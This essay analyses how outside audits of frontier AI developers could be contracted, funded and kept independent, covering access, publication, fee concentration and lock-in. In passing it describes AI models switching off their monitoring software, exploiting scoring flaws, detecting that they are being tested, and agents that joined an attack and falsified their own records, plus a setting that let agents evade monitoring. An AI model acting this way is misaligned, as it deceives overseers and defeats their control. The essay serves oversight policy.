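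### Access and the right to publish

An auditor in Illinois will be entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. For security reasons, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding based on thousands of logs. The contract could instead let the auditor take full notes and store them in a locked room at the developer's office.

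The EU Code is more specific about access to the model itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, this access includes the model's written reasoning, some of its internal calculations, and the version or versions with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator needs a version with few safeguards to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it.

A developer that gives an evaluator a model with few safeguards can reasonably set security conditions, as long as it doesn't also use them to limit what the evaluator can investigate. Outside testers can make security mistakes. For example, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its testers, had misconfigured a test environment for hacking exercises, so the models in it could reach the public internet when they were supposed to be isolated.

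The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 let evaluators use their work in noncommercial research publications only with OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts also make the evaluator's own work and the contract terms confidential, so an evaluator may be unable to tell readers what restrictions it accepted. Under one excerpt, however, information other than trade secrets stops being confidential after two years, and researchers can publish noncommercial results from a publicly available version of the model.

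A developer can be allowed to correct factual errors without having a veto over the auditor's report. For example, it could have ten business days to point out mistakes and identify trade secrets. The auditor would then decide what to change and print any remaining disagreement in an appendix. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is similar in that it gives the company no veto.

In Illinois, the developer publishes the audit report and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The act doesn't give the auditor a right to publish separately. It entitles the state's emergency management agency and attorney general only to a copy "with redactions", so officials would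 have trouble finding out if a developer removed an embarrassing finding by claiming it was a trade secret.

The table compares the rules term by term. "No rule" means that the developer and auditor have to settle the point themselves.

| Term | Act of the Illinois General Assembly | OpenAI's published terms | Rules and proposals elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Developer chooses, every year | OpenAI chooses | EU Code: developer must seek a qualified, independent evaluator. Frontier Model Forum: outside assessment "where appropriate" |
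| Dismissal | No rule | No rule | US public companies: prompt disclosure of departures and disagreements |
| Scope | Compliance with the act's framework and reporting duties | Varies; in independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods | Accord: whether controls, monitoring and detection work |
| Payment and results | No link allowed | No link | Gujarat trial: flat fee, later a bonus for accuracy |
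| Payment date | No rule | No rule | |
| Time for the work | No rule | No rule | AEF-1: often 20 business days or more |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Deeper access where the evaluation needs it | EU Code: includes versions with the fewest safeguards |
| Correction of facts | No rule | OpenAI reviews and approves the text | METR at Anthropic: requests for removal, no veto |
| Publication | By the developer, within 30 days, with redactions | By the evaluator, with OpenAI's written approval | METR at Anthropic: by the evaluator |
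| Shareholdings | Barred in both directions | No rule | |
| Other services | No express rule | No rule | Evaluators' open letter: no other significant business |
| Moves of staff | No rule | No rule | US public companies: one-year gap for top executives |
| Rotation | No rule | No rule | US public companies: lead partner changes after five years |

AEF-1 is the evaluators' own standard. The AI Evaluator Forum planned to release it at a launch event with speakers from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and other organisations. A shared standard can help a small evaluator negotiate, because the evaluator can ask for 20 days as normal practice in its field instead of as a favour.

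### A serious fault a week before release

Suppose an auditor finds, a week before a model's release, that the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it during long tasks. The developer, which wants to keep the release date, replies that the test was badly built and that the model was only following a confusing instruction. An audit contract should provide for this kind of dispute.

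The developer might be right about the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several things that can make a result misleading, including broken tasks and models that exploit flaws in the scoring. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 after human reviewers removed successes that came from such exploits. The playbook recommends that evaluators report the tools, computing budget and checks behind each result. If the developer and the auditor agreed to this reporting before the audit, they could at least argue about the same evidence.

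But a quick retest that finds nothing wouldn't settle the matter. The playbook cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so a short retest can miss what a longer one would find. The model may also detect that it is being tested. When Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of this awareness in 52% of samples. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), which is what the auditor thinks it has found.

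If AEF-1's 20 days are a guide, the parties probably can't resolve the technical question in the five business days left before the release date. None of these documents lets the auditor decide whether to delay the release. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a complement to internal safety processes and corporate governance, not a replacement for them. The accord helps more, because the auditor can take its report to the committee of independent directors, which is responsible for making sure that the company fixes problems. But it doesn't require the company to delay a release while the committee considers a report. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will only "aim" to have these committees meet by the end of January 2027.

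The Illinois act would give the public little warning, even once its audit requirement takes effect. If the auditor delivered its report a week before release, the developer could publish it as late as 23 days after release. A separate duty to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours probably wouldn't apply. Most incidents on the act's list involve actual harm. Deception of the developer can count without harm if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, but not if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If the auditor found such deception in the records of everyday internal use, the developer might have to report it.

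Other parts of the act could help. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Calling the model safe without mentioning the dispute could break this rule, unless the developer acted in good faith and its statement was reasonable. The act also protects the developer's own safety staff when they report to the state what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger, but it doesn't appear to give an outside auditor the same protection.

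Under OpenAI's published terms, the auditor would need written approval to disclose the finding before release. One excerpt would let a noncommercial researcher publish results from the released model without approval, but by then the public would already be using it. The EU Code is more helpful because it directs developers to send the EU's AI Office any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, so a regulator might learn about the fault. Like the other documents, the Code has no procedure for settling a dispute between the evaluator and the developer.

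The contract can set out a procedure for handling a disputed finding before a model is released. The developer might have two days to answer the finding in writing, and an expert chosen in advance by both sides would then have three days to give an opinion. The finding, the answer and the opinion would all go to the independent directors and, where the law allows, to a regulator before release. If the directors released the model anyway, the published report would have to describe the disagreement, though it could leave out details that would help an attacker. This procedure wouldn't guarantee the right decision, but nobody involved could later claim not to have known about the fault.

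### Checking the auditors

These terms do little if nobody enforces them. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the required audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. An audit costs $4 million in the illustrative market, so skipping it would be cheaper even at the higher maximum fine, though the damage to the developer's reputation would probably cost more than the fine. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless or dishonest work.

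To accredit an auditor, an outside body examines the firm's skills, methods and safeguards against conflicts of interest before it starts work, and can withdraw its approval later. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, so common entry requirements could help buyers tell serious firms from weak ones. Desai points to a new joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

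Accreditation could also favour large firms that are good at paperwork over small evaluators that are good at finding faults. Desai acknowledges that assurance professionals and technical evaluators have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Accreditation also deals mainly with incompetence rather than dishonesty, since Gujarat's auditors were dishonest despite having certificates.

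Back-checks like those in Gujarat deal more directly with dishonesty. In AI, they would require access to the first auditor's logs and test settings and to the same version of the model. The Illinois act requires developers to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but has no similar requirement for old model versions or test logs. The contract should require the developer and auditor to keep both.

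Firms that audit public companies have a permanent overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created it in 2002 to register these firms, set standards for their audits and inspect samples of their work. The law called for yearly inspections of firms that audited more than 100 public companies and inspections at least every three years for the rest. The board could fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies, and it answered to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

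A similar body for AI could inspect a much larger share of audits, because there would be so few. Suppose it re-examined two of the six illustrative audits each year and had a 60% chance of spotting a falsely favourable report in each audit it re-examined. A lenient auditor's chance of exposure would be 2/6 × 0.6 = 20%, slightly more than the 17% at which honesty becomes more profitable for an auditor with all six developers as clients. For an auditor with only two clients, that threshold is 50%, so the body would have to re-examine five of the six audits.

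An auditor with a single client would also need to face a fine. Leniency protects its profit of $0.4 million, and exposure costs it that profit plus the fine, F. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, honesty pays when 0.2 × (0.4 + F) is more than 0.4, so the fine must be above $1.6 million. A fine that large could close a small nonprofit, so banning the individuals responsible might be better than fining the whole organisation.

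The overseer would need its own experts. It would have to recruit them from the same small group as the developers and evaluators do, so it would need rules on shareholdings and job moves too. It would also need a legal right to see auditors' notes. The Illinois act keeps such notes out of public records if state officials obtain them, but doesn't entitle officials to demand them.

A federal overseer would probably be more practical than one in each state. The Illinois act lets a developer comply through a federal law that the state has designated, if that law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections.

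## Dependence on a single client

A good contract protects an evaluator less if the evaluator can't afford to lose the client. Fee concentration is the share of its income that comes from one client. Financial auditors have had numerical limits on fee concentration for years, usually 10% or 15% of the firm's fees.

Under the international code of ethics for accountants, an audit firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from a listed company, bank or other public-interest client for two years in a row must tell the client's board and consider having an outside accountant review the audit. After five years in a row, the firm normally has to give up the client. The UK's Ethical Standard is stricter and bars a firm from auditing a listed company that it expects to regularly provide more than 10% of its fee income. The limit for most other clients is 15%.

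### Six clients are too few

An auditor whose only clients are six developers must get at least a sixth of its income, or 16.7%, from one of them. It would exceed both limits even if it won every audit in the market and all six paid the same.

The auditor can lower this share by earning money elsewhere. If it has n equal clients among the developers and gets a fraction x of its income from other sources, each developer supplies (1 − x) ÷ n. To keep that share within a limit L, the auditor needs

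x ≥ 1 − nL

With six clients, x must be at least 10% under the 15% limit and at least 40% under the 10% limit. The table also gives the amounts in dollars, using the illustrative fixed price of $4.4 million per audit.

| Developers audited | Share of income from each, with no other income | Other income needed for a 15% limit | Other income needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7% | 10% ($2.9 million) | 40% ($17.6 million) |
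| 3 | 33.3% | 55% ($16.1 million) | 70% ($30.8 million) |
| 2 | 50% | 70% ($20.5 million) | 80% ($35.2 million) |
| 1 | 100% | 85% ($24.9 million) | 90% ($39.6 million) |

The limit effectively sets a minimum size for auditors. An auditor that charges $4.4 million for an audit needs a total income of at least $29.3 million to meet the 15% limit, or $44 million to meet the 10% limit. The easiest way to reach that income is to audit all six developers, so a strict limit would make it harder to have several specialist auditors.

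A large consultancy can easily meet the limit. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so a $4.4 million audit would supply less than 0.01% of it. Even $200 million a year, its likely spending on the joint effort with Anthropic, is about 0.3%. The fees that Enron paid Arthur Andersen in 2000 were about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which would have satisfied any of these rules. But Andersen's Houston office and the partner in charge of the audit depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. The UK standard partly addresses this problem. Where partners don't share profits across the whole firm, it applies the limit to the part of the firm that determines the audit partner's pay. An AI rule should probably apply its limit to the team or practice that does the audit.

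A single-year limit on a client's share of revenue could also penalize an auditor for investigating that client. Suppose six developers each pay $3.3 million for a core audit, and one also reimburses $5.0 million in investigation costs because the auditor found suspicious evidence. That developer now supplies $8.3 million of the auditor's $24.8 million in revenue, or 33%. Measuring the share over several years would help, as would excluding reimbursed investigation costs, since the auditor makes no profit on them.

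### When concealment pays

In a 1981 paper on the size of audit firms, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained why a client's share of income should affect an auditor's honesty. A new auditor spends money learning about the client, and the client would have to spend money to replace the auditor. The auditor can therefore earn extra profits in later years, which it loses if the client leaves. Those profits give it a reason to keep quiet about a problem, though doing so could damage its reputation with other clients.

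Concealment pays when the expected profit that the auditor keeps by pleasing the client is greater than its expected loss from discovery. In a slightly extended form, the argument becomes

q × s × V > p × λ × V

If an auditor reports a problem, the client leaves with probability q, taking a share s of the value of the auditor's future profits. The expected loss is therefore qs of that value. If the auditor conceals the problem, someone discovers the concealment with probability p, which destroys a fraction λ of the same value, so the expected loss is pλ. Concealment is more profitable than reporting when s is greater than pλ ÷ q.

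The next table assumes that the client is certain to leave if the auditor reports the problem (q = 1). It shows how high the chance of discovery must be before the auditor is better off being honest.

| Client's share of profits | If discovery destroys all profits | If discovery destroys half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 33.3% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | No chance is high enough |

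A limit of 10% or 15% may work well in accounting, where creditors and courts often go through the books after a company fails. It would do less in AI if discovery is rare. At a 5% chance of discovery, honesty pays only if each client supplies less than 5% of profits. That would require more than 20 equal clients, and there aren't that many frontier developers. Having outsiders re-examine audits would raise p. Requiring developers to explain publicly why an auditor left should lower q, because dismissing an honest auditor would become more embarrassing. If q fell to 25%, an auditor with six equal clients would need only about a 4% chance of discovery for honesty to pay.

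The inequality also suggests that fee limits use the wrong measure, because the auditor's incentive depends on profits, and a client that pays 10% of the fees may supply 30% of the profits. The incentive also depends on whether the auditor would lose its other income after a scandal. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $0.4 million from one developer and $2.0 million from an unrelated software business whose customers wouldn't care about a bad audit. The developer supplies only 17% of its profits, but if a bad audit were discovered, the auditor would lose no more than the $0.4 million it was protecting. Concern for its reputation therefore gives it no more reason to be honest than if the developer were its only source of income.

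That software income would still be useful, because the auditor could use it to pay its staff after losing the developer as a client. DeAngelo omits this benefit by treating the auditor as a firm that weighs average gains and losses. A small nonprofit may give the risk of closure much more weight than such an average does.

### What the accounts don't show

METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, so it doesn't depend on them as measured by fees. But the companies give it free tokens and access, and a limit on fees wouldn't cover this in-kind support.

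A theft disclosed by METR (2026) gives some idea of how much credit developers give evaluators. In March, attackers stole one of METR's keys to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The developer had provided the credits for free, so METR had no bill to monitor. It also had no way to set a spending limit on the key at the time, and its staff were used to running very large experiments. An evaluator that paid for its own tokens would probably have noticed the theft sooner.

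METR could replace $600,000 of credits with donations. But access to an unreleased model, a model's hidden reasoning or a version without the usual safeguards has no market price, so it is hard to count as a percentage of income.

A count of evaluations may be a better guide to dependence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which involved a partnership with the developer. METR takes no income from OpenAI, but nine of those 12 reports covered at least one OpenAI model and so relied at least partly on OpenAI's cooperation. The other three partnership reports covered only Anthropic models. The remaining three of the 15, which had no company involvement, covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone could download.

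Fee limits also don't address the attraction of future jobs at the developers. METR wrote in a fundraising post that it has to compete with the developers for researchers, and that its fundraising limits its recruiting to some degree because pay at the developers has risen so fast. But METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Both can be true because base salary excludes shares, which can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing company.

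Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships. This disclosure should include in-kind support. For each developer, an evaluator could publish the fees it received, the list price of its free credits and the number of days it had access to unreleased models. Free credits can make even a paid evaluator more dependent on one developer. If six developers each pay $4.4 million and one adds $2 million of credits, that developer's share of the evaluator's total support rises from 16.7% to about 22.5%.

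### Donors, fees and investors

Evaluators that don't want to depend on developers' fees have mostly turned to donors. METR's supporters include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. METR's first institutional-scale funding came through one initiative, the Audacious Project, which raised about $38 million for a joint effort with the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

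METR appears to have become stricter about donors. In the fundraising post, it allowed donations from some employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. This policy is sensible because an organisation that needs access could hardly promise to have no conflicts.

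Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, takes donations and does paid work for developers. Its *Funders* page lists evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, and several projects for OpenAI. One of the OpenAI projects was to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose ownership later caused a dispute. Epoch AI gives no amounts for this work, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its fee income comes from any one developer.

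The page does give amounts for donations. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million disclosed, or roughly 96%. A single gift in October 2026 accounted for $22.7 million. The list leaves out donations below $70,000, but they are unlikely to change the share much. If Coefficient Giving were an audit client, its share would be more than six times the 15% limit.

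Dependence on a donor differs from dependence on a client because the donor is not usually the organisation being evaluated. Coefficient Giving has no obvious reason to want a flattering score for one company's model, although some donors' fortunes come from the developers. A dominant donor can still influence which questions an evaluator studies. The evaluator could also have to close if the donor lost interest and stopped funding it, which might make it cautious about criticising the donor's other grantees. The ICML study of system cards found concentrated funding across the field, so Epoch AI's funding may not be unusual.

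Before Epoch AI accepts a paid project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients, and it spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. It also invests part of its funds in shares in semiconductor and AI companies, so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. A body that audits those companies should not do the same.

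*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo Research generally requests fair market value from the organisations it works for, at least until the field has developed other ways to pay evaluators. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies whose models it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in that company's evaluation.

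In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its experience as a nonprofit may help explain this choice. In December 2024, it was still looking for donors who would commit to seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). Apollo argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors, led by the venture capital firm 50Y, to build safety products, while philanthropy continues to pay for its governance work and some of its research.

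Apollo Research's main product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write code. Apollo's *Reducing the risk* page describes the customers as growing companies that build agents and large multinationals. Sales to these customers could bring Apollo's fee concentration well below the lowest level possible with six developers as its only clients. But Apollo also planned to offer its products first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, and some of those may be developers whose models it evaluates. Apollo's four published conflict-of-interest rules don't mention product sales to such a company. They should, because a developer could reward a lenient report by buying more software.

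Investors also create pressure, because they want the company to grow. To guard against this, Apollo reserves two board seats, once the board is large enough, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. On a board of three, he can't outvote the other two directors, but he can make it harder for them to compromise the mission quietly.

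Irregular, which tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and fraud, is a more conventional start-up. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million of investment, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, when it had annual revenue in the millions. Holmes reported in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all hired the company. If those three supplied all its revenue, at least one would account for a third or more. The $80 million would help Irregular survive losing a client. But the company advertised its work with OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced the investment, so losing either might harm it beyond the lost fees.

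### An unpaid investigation at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, published in August 2026, is a useful test of whether refusing fees makes an evaluator independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to analyse the evidence. The credits were worth as much as the auditor's whole expected profit in the illustrative audit, though they were spent on the work and were not profit.

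OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could study. It set the period of study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later stage in which agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were similar to questions METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and OpenAI's own investigation and plans to fix the problem.

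Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers as well. But OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, raised the limits on how fast the team could use its models, and twice invited the team back after it raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The team substantially revised its report as a result. Its willingness to write down what was missing seems to have helped it get that information.

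OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after hearing OpenAI's comments. In return, they could state whether OpenAI had made any undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions, and they stated that it had not.

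Wijk and colleagues explained in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. This is a clear example of dependence without fees. Outside its investigations, METR also showed its August post about the stolen credits to several AI companies before publication and made minor changes to the wording.

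Even so, the report was unflattering to OpenAI. It described about 1,200 agents that communicated when they should have been isolated, about 700 that joined the attack, and agents that falsified parts of their own records. We can't tell whether a paid evaluator would have written the same report, because OpenAI didn't commission one for comparison. The lack of a fee also doesn't fully explain METR's terms, because Hugging Face had already published its own account of the attack and OpenAI needed an outsider whom people would believe.

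Refusing fees probably gave METR some independence. OpenAI couldn't withhold payment during a dispute over wording, and METR could have withdrawn without cutting anyone's salary, though it would have risked losing access to the next incident. Most of the restrictions in this case came from OpenAI's control of the evidence, so whether OpenAI paid METR would have made little difference to them.

Donors also end up paying for work that benefits some of the world's richest companies. The six illustrative audits would cost donors $24 million a year, so the $71 million in commitments that METR raised would cover almost three years of them if METR did nothing else. If developers paid a fair price for audits, donors could support work that no company would buy.

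Two outside experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents, demand documents and testimony, and bring in groups such as METR to help. An evaluator working for such a body would still need funding, but it would no longer need to stay on good terms with the developer to see the evidence.

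## Lock-in between developer and evaluator

Lock-in occurs when a party accepts worse terms because changing supplier or client would cost too much. It can arise even if both sides had plenty of choice when they signed. An evaluator depends on a developer for access, but the developer can also come to depend on the evaluator. After a year of working together, each has knowledge, software and habits that it would have to rebuild with somebody else.

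### From many bidders to two parties

The economist Oliver Williamson explained how lock-in happens in *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), his Nobel Prize lecture. A buyer may start with many bidders. The winner then invests in equipment, skills or capacity that would be worth less to any other customer. When the contract comes up for renewal, rivals who haven't made these investments are at a disadvantage, so the buyer and seller negotiate with little outside competition.

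Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated the danger of lock-in with a printing press. Its owner charges a publisher $5,500 a day, of which $4,000 pays off the press and $1,500 covers running it. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore cut its offer to just above $3,500, and the owner still does better to accept. This is hold-up, which means using the other side's sunk, relationship-specific investment to force better terms after signing. The owner can do the same to the publisher by inventing a breakdown when the publisher has nowhere else to print.

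A written contract gives limited protection because excuses are hard to disprove and lawsuits are slow. Klein and colleagues point out that newspapers usually own their presses while book publishers usually don't, because waiting for another printer is a much bigger problem for a daily newspaper than for a book. A developer that needs an audit before next week's release likewise can't wait for another evaluator.

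Companies often solve lock-in with a supplier by buying the supplier. Boeing outsourced fuselage production for its 787 to Vought, which had to invest heavily in specialised assets. Boeing later took over the plant. An AI developer can't do the same with its auditor, because the audit would no longer be independent.

### What loses value when the relationship ends

Evaluators make several kinds of investment that are worth less with another client.

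| Investment | What the evaluator can use elsewhere | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Software | General code for running tests | Connections to one developer's logs, permissions and monitoring |
| Security clearance | Certification, secure laptops and trained staff | The developer's own vetting and accounts |
| Staff knowledge | Skill in testing models | Familiarity with one developer's weak points |
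| Private test sets | Tests that it owns and has kept secret | Tests that the developer owns or has seen |
| Embedded teams | The people | Contacts inside the company, and notes that can't leave the building |

Some of an evaluator's security spending carries over from one developer to another. METR has six levels of confidentiality and a security certification, which help it work with any developer. But it makes a secret copy of its software for each evaluation of an unreleased model, and only the researchers involved can see what the model produces. These restrictions protect the developer's secrets but probably also make those researchers harder to replace.

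Knowledge of one company's systems can be the most valuable of these investments. In a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting could mislabel the activity of internal AI agents, so that Anthropic's monitoring would probably miss it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. That knowledge would be of little direct use in evaluating Google's systems.

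### A $1.5 million hold-up

Suppose an evaluator agrees to audit one developer three times. Each audit costs $3.5 million to run, and the evaluator must first spend $1.5 million on tools that work only with this developer's systems. The total cost is $12.0 million, or an average of $4.0 million per audit, as in the illustrative market. The agreed fee is $4.4 million per audit.

Once the evaluator has built the tools, the developer offers only $3.6 million per audit and blames a budget cut. The lowest fee that the evaluator should accept is

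F = 3.5 + R ÷ 3

where R is the amount, in millions of dollars, that it would keep or recover by walking away. Before it builds the tools, R is the whole $1.5 million. Afterwards, R is only what the tools are worth elsewhere.

| Situation | Lowest acceptable fee per audit |
|---|---|
| Before building the tools | $4.0 million |
| Afterwards, if the tools are worth nothing elsewhere | $3.5 million |
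| Afterwards, if the tools are worth $0.6 million elsewhere | $3.7 million |

If the tools are worth nothing elsewhere, the evaluator should take the $3.6 million, because it would lose $1.2 million over the three audits but $1.5 million by leaving. These figures assume that its staff have no other paid work. If they could earn $0.4 million in profit elsewhere in the time each audit takes, every fee in the table would rise by $0.4 million, but the gap between the before and after fees would stay the same.

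A rich developer probably cares little about saving $0.8 million on an audit. It may care much more about the wording of the report, the number of days allowed for testing or an extra model version. An evaluator that would accept a much lower fee to keep the client might also give in on these points, and the hold-up would not appear in its accounts.

Evaluators that expect this treatment will avoid building specialised tools, as Klein and colleagues predict of any supplier that fears lock-in. An evaluator could use only tests that work through the ordinary interface of every developer's models, but it would then be unlikely to find a flaw like the one in Anthropic's monitoring.

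The threat of losing future business restrains both sides. A developer known for breaking its promises would struggle to attract the few good evaluators. But confidentiality clauses can stop an evaluator from warning other evaluators.

### When the evaluator has the upper hand

After the first audit, the evaluator can also put pressure on the developer. A replacement would have to spend $1.5 million on its own tools and $7.0 million on running the two remaining audits, and might want a profit of $0.8 million. Suppose the developer would also spend $0.7 million of its own staff's time on vetting and training the replacement. Switching would then cost the developer $10.0 million, or $5.0 million for each remaining audit, so the existing evaluator could ask for almost $5.0 million per audit.

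The fee for the remaining audits could therefore be between $3.5 million and $5.0 million, depending on how much the contract and concern for reputation restrain each side. If no other qualified evaluator could start in time, the $5.0 million limit would no longer apply.

One reason an evaluator might underbid for the first audit is that it expects to charge more later. If it could charge $5.0 million instead of $4.4 million for each of the two later audits, it would gain $1.2 million. It could then offer the first for as little as $3.2 million, which is less than the audit costs to run. Accountants call this lowballing. The low price may look like a bargain to a developer that considers only the first year.

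Lowballing is hard to measure, even in financial auditing. Many studies found that new auditors charged less, but *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?* (Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan, 2020) identified a serious bias in the tests. When a company changes auditors, the old and new firms usually both do some of that year's work, but the company only has to disclose the new firm's fee. A low fee may therefore cover only part of the year's work.

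Huang, Huang and Hairston (2026) accounted for this bias in *Are Audit Fees Discounted in Initial Year Audit Engagements?* and still found discounts. Their sample covered 5,568 company-years between 2007 and 2018, all from foreign companies traded in the United States. The size of the discount varied with the regulatory environment and with how important the client was to the auditor. An AI evaluator with six possible clients would probably consider each very important.

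### Long tenure and compulsory rotation

Studies of financial auditing disagree about whether a company should keep its auditor for years or replace it regularly.

Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds found in 2002 that US companies had lower-quality accounts when their auditor had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight. They found no decline in quality when the auditor had served for nine years or more. In 2004, Carcello and Nagy found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an auditor's first three years. These studies can't show that new auditors caused the problems, because troubled companies may change auditors more often.

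Italy is a better test because it has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. In 2015, Cameran, Francis and colleagues reported that incoming auditors there worked about 17% more hours in the first year but charged about 16% less. The auditors charged unusually high fees in later years, which fits the theory of lowballing. Audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later, so compulsory rotation appears to have done some harm.

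Other studies are more favourable to rotation. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that when Chinese companies had to change the lead partner on their audit, auditors made more corrections to the accounts in the old partner's final year and the new partner's first. The old partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon see the work. Singer and Zhang (2018) found that auditors with longer tenure were slower to discover misstatements.

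Rotation also costs money. When the US Congress's audit office surveyed large accounting firms in 2003, most expected a first-year audit under compulsory rotation to cost over 20% more than later ones. Those firms had an obvious interest in the answer, but AI evaluators could face a bigger increase. In the illustrative case, a developer that changed evaluators every n years would have an average audit cost, in millions of dollars, of

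3.5 + 1.5 ÷ n

This comes to $5.0 million with a new evaluator every year, $4.0 million with a change every three years and $3.65 million with a change every ten.

If AI audits resemble Italian financial audits, under a three-year limit every audit would come from the early years, when audits are weaker. EU rules generally let a firm audit a listed company for ten years, and countries can extend this to 20 if the company holds a public tender. Ten years seems too long for AI, where a developer's systems may change so much in two years that even the existing evaluator has to rebuild most of its tools. Changing evaluators at that point would cost much less than the formula suggests.

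### Moving into the developer's office

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that evaluators work inside the developer continuously, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment staff or senior alignment researchers. This would make the developer and evaluator depend on each other much more. The evaluators would examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are able and allowed to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use.

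The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. It would have to publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted and name a senior employee to oversee its response. Serious problems it failed to fix would go to the board or another oversight body, and as a last resort to the government.

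Experience is limited so far. In the Anthropic pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's agent monitoring. The investigation at OpenAI was planned for two days and took six. Both produced useful findings, but neither lasted long enough to show how working in the same office for a year might affect an evaluator's judgement.

An embedded evaluation team gets harder to replace over time. It knows the developer's systems and has the necessary accounts and legal agreements, while a new team might need weeks to get started. The developer would be reluctant to accept that delay, especially during an incident.

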